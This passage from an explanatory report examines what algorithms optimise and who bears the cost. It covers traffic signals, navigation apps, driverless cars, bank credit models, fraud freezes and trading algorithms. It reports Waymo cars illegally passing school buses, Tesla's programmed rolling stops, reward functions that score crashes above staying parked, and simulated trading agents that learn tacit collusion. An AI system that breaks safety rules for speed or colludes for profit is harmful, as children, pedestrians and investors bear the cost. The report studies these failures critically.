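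Better sensors could supply some of the missing information. New South Wales has tested infrared cameras that detect pedestrians at a busy crossing in Manly, a Sydney suburb. The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* claims that the trial cut risk by more than 30%, and announces a second site in Parramatta for 2026. A system cannot minimise pedestrians' total waiting time without some estimate of how many there are, though counting them does not determine how much weight they get.

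### Pittsburgh's smart signals

Pittsburgh installed Surtrac at nine intersections in the East Liberty neighbourhood in 2012. Vehicle travel times fell by 26% and idling time at red lights by 40%, according to Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights*. By 2018 the city had expanded the system to 50 intersections.

Pedestrians and cyclists noticed that they were waiting longer while cars were idling less. Mobility Lab's *In Pittsburgh, machine learning improves traffic for all road users* (2018) describes early complaints from pedestrians about being stranded at signals optimised for cars. The size of the problem is unknown, because neither article gives a measured pedestrian wait and the 40% reduction in idling covers only vehicles.

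Popular Science attributes Surtrac's bias towards vehicles to its cameras, which pointed at vehicles. The scheduling method did not require this bias. Stephen Smith, the Carnegie Mellon professor who led Surtrac's development, said that the same model could schedule pedestrians and bicycles, but that accurate data on them was difficult to get. Pedestrians stop, change direction and walk against the flow, which makes their movements harder to predict.

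Nick Ross, Pittsburgh's chief traffic engineer, said that the original system "was very good at moving cars" but had flaws common to adaptive signals. The city and developers treated the longer waits as something to fix, which suggests that the problem was a wrong target rather than a conflict of interest. Mobility Lab credits local community groups with helping the operators respond quickly. TribLive reported that pedestrians near Bakery Square, a shopping and office development, complained that the walk lights' timing was confusing, and the city had to adjust it.

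A later upgrade changed the software more substantially. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* says that new coordination between traffic and walk signals would "significantly increase pedestrian crossing time". But people had complained about the wait, which a longer crossing time does not necessarily shorten. The average wait would fall if the walk signal itself lasted longer, because more people would arrive while it was on. In a 90-second cycle, extending the walk signal from 10 seconds to 25 cuts the average wait from 36 seconds to 23.

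Smith's group also developed PedPal, an app that lets pedestrians with disabilities request more crossing time at a signal, but it helps only the people who use it. Karen Lightman, who directed the Carnegie Mellon institute that worked with the city, told Mobility Lab that the researchers could show what the technology could do, but policymakers had to choose the priorities.

### When everyone takes the fastest route

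A navigation app usually recommends the fastest route for each driver. Even if its predictions are perfect, this advice can make everyone's journey longer. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described the effect in 1968.

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city centre each morning. They can cross a bridge and then take the northern ring road, or take the southern ring road and then go through a tunnel. Each ring road takes 25 minutes regardless of traffic. The bridge takes $n/50$ minutes when $n$ drivers use it, and so does the tunnel. If 500 drivers take each route, everyone's journey takes $10 + 25 = 35$ minutes.

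A residential street connects the end of the bridge to the start of the tunnel, and driving along it takes 2 minutes. At first only a few local people know about it. A driver who uses it avoids both ring roads and arrives in $10 + 2 + 10 = 22$ minutes. Then an app starts recommending it. If $x$ drivers take the shortcut and the rest divide equally between the main routes, the journey times in minutes are

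$$T_{\text{shortcut}} = 22 + \frac{x}{50}, \qquad T_{\text{main}} = 35 + \frac{x}{100}.$$

| Drivers on the shortcut | Time by the shortcut | Time by a main route | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 35 | 35.0 |
| 150 | 25 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| 300 | 28 | 38 | 35.0 |
| 600 | 34 | 41 | 36.8 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 45 | 42.0 |

The shortcut is always faster for an individual driver, so accurate advice is always to take it. When all 1,000 drivers do, their journeys take 42 minutes, 7 minutes longer than before. Going back to a main route would take 45 minutes, so nobody gains by switching. Drivers take the shortcut because each considers only their own journey, not the delay they cause everyone else on the bridge and in the tunnel.

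With only 150 drivers on the shortcut, the average journey is slightly shorter than it would be without the shortcut. An app with few users may therefore do no harm to traffic, but the same advice can become harmful as more people follow it. To get the best average, the company would have to send 150 drivers through the shortcut and the other 850 along a route that is 11.5 minutes slower. They might well switch to another app.

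The table also leaves out the people who live on the residential street. They get noise, fumes and a road that is harder to cross, even when the average driver saves time. This is a conflict of interest, because the app can work as intended for its users and the company while making residents worse off.

In January 2018 Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour, blaming navigation apps for the commuters driving through them. A state judge struck down the restrictions later that year. The town's decision does not show how much of the traffic the apps had caused or whether commuters' journeys had become slower overall.

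Waze maintains that it can send drivers along any road that the authorities treat as public and open. This leaves towns to protect their streets through closures, turn restrictions or lower speed limits, which also affect residents. In 2021, Google Maps began recommending a more fuel-efficient route to American drivers by default when it would take about as long as the fastest one. That can reduce emissions, but fuel use does not measure how much a route disturbs the people living along it.

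Surtrac's developers have tried coordinating cars with signals through an update called Routecast, which uses the planned routes of connected cars. Popular Science reports that, in the team's initial tests, this moved traffic through the network up to 35% faster. The gain may not last if smoother roads attract more drivers. A 2011 study by the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found that driving increased when urban areas added road capacity, and Mobility Lab raises the same concern about more efficient signals.

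## Do driverless cars break rules because of what they optimise?

A driverless car that waits for a school bus protects the children getting off but delays its passenger. Its software makes many such trade-offs on every trip. When the car breaks a traffic rule, the cause may be how the software ranks its aims or a mistake about what is happening on the road.

### How a driving system weighs its aims

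In a typical design, perception software turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects, prediction software estimates where each will go, and planning software picks the possible path with the best score. A simple score is

$$\text{score} = w_1\,\text{progress} + w_2\,\text{comfort} - w_3\,\text{collision risk} - w_4\,\text{violations},$$

where the weights $w$ determine how much of one thing the car will give up for another.

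In practice, the items are hard to measure, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) shows for progress, comfort and the law. If progress is the share of the route covered, a car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Late braking may frighten passengers even when it is safe. Penalties for breaking the law include fines, time in court and even prison, which have no common unit. A score that counted only fines would favour breaking the law whenever the time saved outweighed the fine.

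In a weighted sum, enough progress can outweigh any rule violation. Developers can avoid this by requiring every path to obey the rule, but a car that is never allowed to cross a solid line could wait for hours behind a broken-down lorry.

### The crash rates that published reward functions accept

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on driving agents that learn from rewards, and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could calculate how the reward function scored three outcomes: the car completes its trip, crashes halfway, or stays parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked than take a trip that is certain to crash, but seven of the nine functions scored the crash higher than staying parked.

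They also calculated how often a car could crash before a reward function would rate driving no better than staying parked. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip, this happens at the success probability $p$ for which

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10 km trip and loses 250 points if it crashes. A successful trip earns 100 points, a crash halfway earns $50 - 250 = -200$, and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of a successful trip is $p = 2/3$. That is two successful trips for every crash, or one crash every 25 km. For the break-even point to be one crash every 500,000 km, the penalty would have to be 5 million points.

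Even the strictest of the nine functions would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, based on Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of that driver's crash rate. One of the nine was designed for a racing game, so real-world safety standards do not apply to it.

If the penalty for crashing is high, an agent that crashes constantly early in training may learn that the best policy is never to move, so researchers have a reason to keep the penalty low. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves. All eight research teams that described their methods had instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. With that approach, a badly weighted reward can go unnoticed until the car meets a situation that nobody tested.

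These were research projects, so the results do not show what weights commercial driverless cars use.

### Waymo and the school buses

Every American state requires vehicles to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped beside such a bus in Atlanta and then drove around it, close to children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that other incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

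By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 such incidents since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). On 20 November the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district says Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

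Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November. On 1 December, according to the school police chief quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025), another of its cars passed an Austin bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, but all of them already had the fix, so the recall did not change how they drove.

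The violations continued in January and March 2026. In November NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

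The fix did not stop every violation, but it may have reduced the rate. By March 2026 Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week, according to EVwire. If they averaged two million miles a week before the fix was completed and three million after, they would have covered about 18 million miles from mid-September until its completion and about 57 million from then until the end of March. At those mileages, about 60% of violations would have come after the fix even if it had halved the number per mile. A better comparison would use the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus, a figure NHTSA requested from the company in December 2025.

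The lack of citations since March is encouraging but weak evidence. A citation requires somebody to report the violation, and Austin's buses carry cameras that many other districts' buses may lack. The period also includes the summer holidays. Waymo's recall report lists an event on 22 September 2025 that the company found through its own monitoring and that brought no citation.

### Wrong target, perception error or staffing error?

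Waymo explained the autumn violations in its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they might be in its way and drove on. The fix prevents the software from putting getting out of the bus's way ahead of staying stopped for it.

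This account involves both a bad prediction and a bad priority. The features had existed before August without causing this behaviour, which suggests the prediction was at fault. But if the software had given the stop signal enough priority, the car would have stayed still despite the bad prediction.

An invented model shows why the two are hard to separate from outside. Let $q$ be the software's estimated probability that the car is blocking the bus, and $s$ its estimated probability that the bus's stop signals are active. Let $I$ be the penalty for blocking a bus and $B$ the penalty for passing one illegally. The car moves if $qI > sB$.

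| Situation | $q$ | $s$ | $I$ | $B$ | $qI$ | $sB$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.3 | 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | Stays |
| Bad prediction | 0.6 | 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.95 | Moves |
| Signals missed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Moves |
| Penalty for passing too low | 0.3 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.48 | Moves |
| Higher penalty, bad prediction | 0.6 | 0.95 | 2 | 100 | 1.2 | 95 | Stays |
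| Higher penalty, signals ruled out | 0.3 | 0.001 | 2 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Moves |

A camera on the bus records the same violation in all four cases where the car moves. The last row shows that a much higher penalty for passing a bus doesn't help if the system wrongly concludes that the signals are off.

Something similar happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, on a road with two through lanes in each direction. It then sent a prompt to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

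The wrong answer suggests human error, but the worker may have had a poor view, too little time or a badly designed screen. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how driverless car companies use remote workers. The software's priorities may also have contributed. The car could have waited until the bus left, so asking for help was useful mainly because it might let the car move sooner. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

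In its recall report, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all from before the fix was complete. Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, so at least eight must have had a different cause or one Waymo had not identified.

Investigators could separate the explanations by using the car's internal records to replay an incident in simulation, with the prediction or the signal reading corrected. If the car then stays still, the original estimate was at fault, and if it still moves, the priorities are wrong. NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the necessary material in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), including planned paths, predicted movements of other road users, video of remote assistance and the rules for deciding when a car may pass a bus.

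Even with such records, there may be more than one cause. In June 2026 Waymo recalled software that could drive its cars into motorway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software wrongly prioritising avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

Waymo's managers, not its software, decided to keep operating during school hours. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks when a company should suspend service once it knows that its cars are breaking road rules, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in them. This looks like a conflict of interest, because Waymo had a commercial reason to continue while the children bore the risk. The best argument for continuing is that human drivers would have made many of the same trips, possibly with more crashes. But that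 isn't a reason to go without safety drivers near schools before Waymo had shown that the fix worked.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's cars broke a traffic law because its engineers had programmed them to. In October 2020 the company added a "rolling stop" feature to the test version of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. The feature let a car continue at up to 5.6 mph through junctions where every driver must stop.

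NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a Tesla to roll through an all-way stop. For example, the driver had to have enabled the feature, and the car had to detect no relevant pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars nearby. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

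Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that "there were no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Many human drivers do the same. But his argument relies on the car detecting everyone nearby. A full stop gives the system and the driver more time to notice anyone the car missed at first.

Tesla intended its cars to make rolling stops, so the behaviour was neither a plain error nor the result of a wrong target. It saved the driver a few seconds, while other people at the junction bore part of any extra risk, which makes it a mild conflict of interest. Tesla's fix was simpler than Waymo's because it only had to turn off one feature.

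### How a safer car can still endanger children

The latest peer-reviewed evidence supports Waymo's claim that its cars crash less often than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, using mileage supplied by Waymo. Compared with human drivers on similar roads in the same places, Waymo's cars had fewer crashes that caused injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployment. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

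Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar conclusion in *Rise of the machines* (2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed. They read the crash reports that companies had filed and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives results by city, ranging from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

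The operators write the accounts in these reports, which can affect how others interpret a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to code the accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model identified only seven of these from the written accounts.

Both crash-rate studies use data from before the August 2025 software release, so neither can show its effect. Even a newer study of the same kind probably wouldn't show it, because passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, the 26 violations that the Austin and Atlanta schools had recorded by early December 2025 would add 0.026 injuries on average. A hundred times as many violations would add 2.6. Waymo estimates that its cars had 707 fewer injury crashes than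 human drivers would have had over 220 million miles, according to EVwire, so even that increase would barely change the total.

Waymo's low average crash rate is a good reason to prefer its cars to human drivers, but it does not justify leaving a known fault unfixed. A Waymo car that stops for school buses would keep nearly all the safety benefits, and its passengers would wait only a little longer. The benefits and risks also fall on different people. Many of the avoided injuries would have been to people in cars at intersections, while the school bus violations endanger children who cross because they expect traffic to stop.

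Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said without giving figures that the November fix had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). He may be right, since five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January. But a fault in Waymo's software can repeat the mistake in thousands of cars until the company corrects it, whereas a human driver's mistake affects only one car.

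## What do banks' algorithms optimise, and who bears the cost?

Banks use algorithms to decide who can borrow, how much credit to offer, which accounts to freeze and when to trade. The bank's interests match other people's much more closely in some of these uses than in others. When a borrower defaults on a loan, the bank loses money and the borrower may lose a car, a home or access to credit for years. But interest and fees are income for the bank and a cost to the customer.

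### How a lender sets its cut-off

In an invented example, a bank makes \$800 on a \$10,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses \$7,200 if the borrower defaults. If $p$ is the predicted chance of default, the expected profit in dollars is

$$(1-p)\times 800 \;-\; p \times 7200.$$

This is zero when $p = 800/8000$, or 10%. The bank makes \$480 on average from an applicant with a 4% risk and loses \$160 on one with a 12% risk, so it sets its cut-off at 10%.

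The break-even rate depends on price as well as risk. If the bank charged enough interest to make \$1,800 on a repaid loan, it could accept a default risk of up to 20%, as long as the higher payments did not cause more defaults. If it sold the loan to investors who agreed to bear half of any loss, it could lend at the original price to people with a risk of up to 18%.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, describe a mortgage lender's profit on each loan with a similar formula,

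$$\alpha + \beta R - \gamma\delta - c,$$

where $\alpha$ is revenue other than interest, $\beta R$ is the interest the lender keeps, $\gamma\delta$ is its expected loss from default and $c$ is its other costs. Every term is money that the lender gains or loses.

Of every 100 rejected applicants with a 12% risk of default, 88 would have repaid. The bank's calculation counts each of these 88 as \$800 of missed profit, whether they wanted the loan for a holiday or for a car they needed to get to work. It also leaves out the harm that default does to the borrower.

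Including the borrower's interests could justify either more lending or less. If a repaid loan is worth \$1,000 to the borrower and a default does the borrower \$3,000 of harm, the break-even default risk rises from 10% to 15%. If a default does \$12,000 of harm, it falls to 8.6%, so a bank that still lends at up to 10% risk is lending to some people who would be better off without the loan.

### Selective labels and thin credit files

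A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. This is an example of the *selective labels* problem, in which outcomes are recorded only for cases decided one way. A bank that turned down everyone with a short credit history would never learn how many of them would have repaid. Its model could look accurate on the loans it made while wrongly rejecting people who would have repaid, year after year.

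Blattner and Nelson estimated the missing outcomes in two ways, using credit reports from 2009 to 2017 in a dataset covering 50 million Americans. One was to check whether rejected mortgage applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, over the next two years. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan on file. Repayment of other debts is an imperfect substitute for mortgage repayment, since someone short of money may pay the mortgage and miss a card payment.

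They also used the timing of official examinations of how well banks serve their local communities. Banks lend more readily just before an examination, so the extra borrowers show how risky it is to lend to people just below the usual cut-off.

VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default less accurately for disadvantaged groups. Its AUROC, the measure of ranking accuracy used for the sepsis model, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest. About half of each gap came from differences in what the credit files contained. The AUROC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were roughly twice as likely to have only one or two. Files showing a serious past default were also less informative.

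Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 variables. Fitting a separate model for each group made no meaningful difference to the gap, and neither did giving the groups equal weight in training. In the hospital case, developers could find more of the sick Black patients by changing the label. In lending, the label is already close to what the lender wants to predict, so the problem is mostly prediction error that affects some groups more than others. Correcting it requires more informative data.

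Blattner and Nelson estimate that the random error in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. A rational lender relies less on a noisy score and more on the average for similar applicants, so a reliable borrower with a noisy score is less likely to be recognised as reliable.

For example, suppose the average applicant has a default risk of 12%, the cut-off is 10%, and two people have scores that indicate a risk of 6%. If the first person's score is as noisy as the true risk is variable, the lender gives the score and the average equal weight, estimates a risk of 9% and approves the loan. If the second person's score has 2.2 times the noise, its weight falls to

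$$\frac{1}{1+2.2^2} \approx 0.17.$$

The lender then estimates a risk of 11% and turns that person down. Noise can also help an applicant. If the average applicant would qualify, a lender that gives little weight to scores will approve some people whose low scores were accurate.

In Blattner and Nelson's simulations of the mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise for all groups cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the increase in minority approvals came from loans that lenders had refused even though approving them would have been efficient. These estimates hold everything else in the market constant, and the researchers inferred race from names and addresses.

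Lending decisions can also create a feedback loop, because a person who cannot get a loan cannot build the credit record that would help them get one later. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis".

### Who gains from more accurate predictions

A more accurate model can raise some people's predicted risk while lowering others'. If an old model gives 100 people a 10% risk each, a better one might assign 5% to 50 of them and 15% to the other 50. The average is still 10%, but half of them now qualify for cheaper loans and the other half must pay more or go without. A group with more people in the riskier half can end up worse off on average, even though the predictions have improved.

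*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional statistical models with machine learning for predicting default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In a simple model of the credit market based on these predictions, machine learning also widened the differences in interest rates between and within racial groups.

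They considered two explanations. A flexible model might find more complicated relationships between, say, income and default, or it might work out an excluded characteristic, such as race, from the other data. The first explanation accounted for most of the effect, so stopping a model from working out a borrower's race would probably not remove much of the difference. The study shows what would happen if lenders in a simplified market adopted such models, and doesn't measure what real lenders charged after adopting them.

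### The Earnest settlement

Earnest Operations is an American company that makes and refinances student loans. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts \$2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations and terms.

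Until September 2017, Earnest scored refinancing applications using inputs that included the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. An applicant with a good job and no missed payments could therefore get a lower score because other people from the same college had defaulted. The attorney general challenged the use of this rate, alleging that it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants.

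She also challenged a rule that Earnest used until June 2023, which rejected applicants without at least a green card (US permanent residence) before assessing whether they could repay.

Another allegation concerned the reasons Earnest gave rejected applicants, which American law requires to be specific. Staff chose them from a menu that sometimes left out factors the model used, such as the college's default rate, and they picked another reason when the right one was missing. Sometimes the software gave no reason, and an employee who couldn't see how the model had reached its decision had to work out why it had rejected the applicant.

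According to the attorney general, Earnest also built its model for new student loans at least partly to copy its past decisions on refinancing applications. Such a model learns which applicants the company approved, not which ones repaid, so reproducing those decisions perfectly would mean repeating every mistake in them.

Earnest agreed to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and a ranking of colleges in its models, and to drop the green card rule wherever it was still in use. It must also use models whose decisions people can interpret, test its models every year for unfair effects, and report to the attorney general. The company denied the allegations and did not admit to breaking any law. Because the case settled, no court decided whether a college's default rate helped to predict repayment, or whether Earnest could have predicted repayment equally well without it. The settlement does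 not include the size of the racial differences.

### Algorithms compared with loan officers

Defenders of statistical lending argue that the realistic alternative is a human loan officer, who may be less consistent and more prejudiced. Some of the allegations against Earnest support this argument. Until 2018, its underwriters could in practice override the model on approvals and prices. They had no written policy for these exceptions, and they discussed their own biases in internal messages. Applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results, and an underwriter could offer someone a better rate for working at a top law firm.

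In a 2019 study of American mortgages, Robert Bartlett and colleagues found that online lenders using algorithms charged Black and Latino borrowers more than comparable White borrowers, but the difference was about 40% smaller than at lenders who dealt with customers face to face.

Data can also let banks lend to people they know little about. Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2025), in *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare*, describe a strategy called "low and grow", in which a card company starts risky customers on a low limit and raises it depending on how they use the card. Among Americans with credit scores below 600, the average limit is \$700 for new cards and \$2,700 five years later. Comparing these averages exaggerates how much a typical limit grows, because many accounts close before then. For cards that stayed open until 2024, the average rose from \$1,300 to \$2,300.

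A small first loan also helps with the selective labels problem, since the bank can lend to somebody it might otherwise have rejected and see whether they repay. The customer benefits from the loan and begins to build a credit history. But the bank also learns in detail how that customer borrows, and it can use this information to increase its profit from them.

### Credit limits and the profit from debt

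Most of the profit from credit cards comes from *revolvers*, customers who carry a balance from month to month and pay interest on it. Bord and colleagues studied whether banks give these customers more credit. They used Federal Reserve data from 2014 to 2024 on 26 banks that together hold more than 70% of the American credit card market. Unlike ordinary credit reports, these data record whether the bank or the customer initiated each change to a customer's credit limit.

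About 12% of credit cards receive a credit limit increase each year, adding some \$160 billion of available credit (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026, *More Credit, More Debt*). Banks initiate about 80% of these increases. Each quarter, almost 4% of customers who carry a balance get an increase they did not ask for, compared with 2% of customers who always pay in full. Increases that customers request occur at the same rate in both groups.

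Customers whose revolving debt is between 30% and 70% of their credit limit are the most likely to have it raised, all else equal. Being in this range raises the probability about as much as having a credit score 60 points higher. A profit-maximising lender might be expected to do this, because people with very little debt pay little interest and those close to their limit are more likely to default.

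Customers tend to borrow more after a bank raises their credit limit. Within about six months, they are using the same share of their limit as before, and their revolving debt has risen by about 30% of the increase. On a \$3,000 increase, that is \$900 of extra debt. At an invented but plausible interest rate of 22%, the customer pays an extra \$198 a year, which the bank counts as a gain in its profit calculation.

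The timing alone does not prove that the higher limit caused the borrowing, since a bank might raise limits for people who were about to borrow anyway. But Bord and colleagues cite a field experiment by Deniz Aydin that varied credit limits and found a causal effect. Debt also rose among customers who were nowhere near their old limit and so could already have borrowed more.

Bord and colleagues could not see the banks' algorithms, so they infer the targeting from who received credit limit increases. They report that many card companies run large experiments to find the limits that make the most money. This closely resembles how a learning controller adjusts to its reward. Banks that mention AI or machine learning more often in their annual reports have a larger share of revolving debt that depends on limit increases. That is weak evidence about what the algorithms do, because a bank can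 mention AI for many other reasons.

The bank has a conflict of interest, because part of its profit is interest on debt that some customers would have been better off without. Other customers benefit, because a higher credit limit can help them get through a period of unemployment or pay for an urgent repair.

To compare the benefits and harms, Bord and colleagues modelled a population in which some people struggle to resist spending and others do not. Banks cannot tell them apart directly, but people who struggle are more likely to carry debt, so they get most of the credit limit increases. Customers who use little or none of their limit almost always benefit from an increase, while those who use more of it are often worse off.

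In the model, banning credit limit increases for revolving borrowers improved average well-being by the same amount as a 1.1% rise in spending. People without self-control problems lost slightly because they had less credit available, but the others gained much more. Requiring the customer's consent worked about as well if people recognised their own self-control problems, and less well if they did not. Britain bans increases for customers in persistent debt, and Canada requires consent.

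The 1.1% figure depends on the model's assumptions about temptation, which Bord and colleagues fitted to aggregate card data. The evidence that banks give more increases to customers who carry debt is much more direct than the evidence on how many of those customers are harmed.

### Fraud alerts and frozen accounts

Banks also use software to look for fraud and money laundering. When it flags an account, the bank may block a payment, freeze the account or close it. Because criminals are rare, most flagged customers can be innocent even if the system is accurate.

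Suppose a bank has a million accounts and criminals use 1,000 of them. Its software flags 90% of the criminal accounts and only 1% of the honest ones. That produces 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about 92% of the flagged accounts belong to honest customers.

Whether to freeze an account depends on whose costs the bank counts. If $q$ is the chance that a flagged account is criminal, $M$ the cost of missing a crime and $F$ the cost of freezing an honest account, freezing is worthwhile when

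$$qM > (1-q)F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

Suppose a missed crime costs the bank \$20,000 in refunds and fines, and a wrongly frozen account costs it \$100 in staff time and lost business. The bank should then freeze any account with a risk of crime above 0.5%. The alerts have an average risk of 8.3%, so it freezes all 10,890 flagged accounts.

An honest customer whose account is frozen could miss a rent payment or be unable to buy food. If this harm averages \$2,000, each mistaken freeze costs \$2,100 in total, and the threshold rises to 9.5%. With this included, freezing every flagged account does more harm than good.

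| Costs counted | Saved by stopping 900 crimes | Cost of 9,990 mistakes | Result of freezing every flagged account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's only | \$18.0 million | \$1.0 million | Gain of \$17.0 million |
| The bank's and honest customers' | \$18.0 million | \$21.0 million | Loss of \$3.0 million |
| The bank's, honest customers' and victims' | \$27.0 million | \$21.0 million | Gain of \$6.0 million |

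The last row assumes that each crime also costs its victims \$10,000 that the bank never refunds. Anyone who judges a bank only by its frozen accounts will overlook these victims, just as a bank that counts only its own costs will overlook the customers who cannot pay their rent.

Instead of freezing an account or ignoring the alert, the bank could hold a single suspicious payment, leave enough money available for food and rent, or have an investigator review the account within a day. Each would reduce the harm to honest customers while keeping most of the protection. A bank that counts only its own \$100 has little financial reason to pay for these options.

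Selective labels can make these systems hard to correct. Once a bank closes an account, it cannot see how the customer would have used it, so it may never learn that an alert was wrong. Customers may also be unable to argue their case effectively, because anti-money-laundering laws commonly forbid banks to tell customers that they have been reported to the authorities.

### Trading algorithms that learn not to compete

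A trader who knows something that others don't can profit by buying or selling before the price changes. But large orders move the price and reveal the information. If several traders know the same thing, they would earn more together if they all traded cautiously, but each could earn more by trading slightly more than the others. Competition normally leads them all to trade more heavily, which reduces their profits and makes prices more accurate.

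Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market like this with traders controlled by reinforcement learning. The algorithms learned to keep their profits above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Yang (2025), discussing the paper, explained that the algorithms used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action. The Manchester traffic-signal agent worked in much the same way.

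Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. In one, the algorithms learned to punish aggressive trading. For example, two traders might each earn 10 per round if both are cautious and 6 if both are aggressive, while a trader who is aggressive alone earns 13. If the other responds by trading aggressively in the next round, the first trader gains 3 once and then loses 4, so staying cautious is more profitable. Neither needs to see the other's orders, because an unusual price can trigger the response.

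The other way requires no punishment and comes from a bias in how the algorithms learn. An algorithm that tries an aggressive trade may lose money through bad luck and lower its estimate of how profitable that trade is. It then stops trying the trade, so it never learns that it would have been profitable on average. If all the algorithms share this bias, they all trade cautiously and so earn more.

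In both cases, the investors who trade with the algorithms and everyone who relies on accurate prices bear the cost. The algorithms do what their developers asked, which is to make money, so in a real market this would be a conflict of interest between the trading firms and other investors.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper says there was none. The distinction matters for competition law, which often depends on proving an agreement, but it makes little difference to an investor who gets a worse price.

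These results come from simulations and are not evidence that any deployed trading system behaves this way. In a real market, firms replace their algorithms, and high profits may attract new competitors. A regulator with records of which orders came from learning algorithms could check whether firms began trading more cautiously after several of them adopted such systems, and whether they traded aggressively after unusual price movements. Higher profits alone would not be evidence of this behaviour, since the algorithms might just be better at predicting prices.

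## What do warehouse and delivery systems give up for speed?

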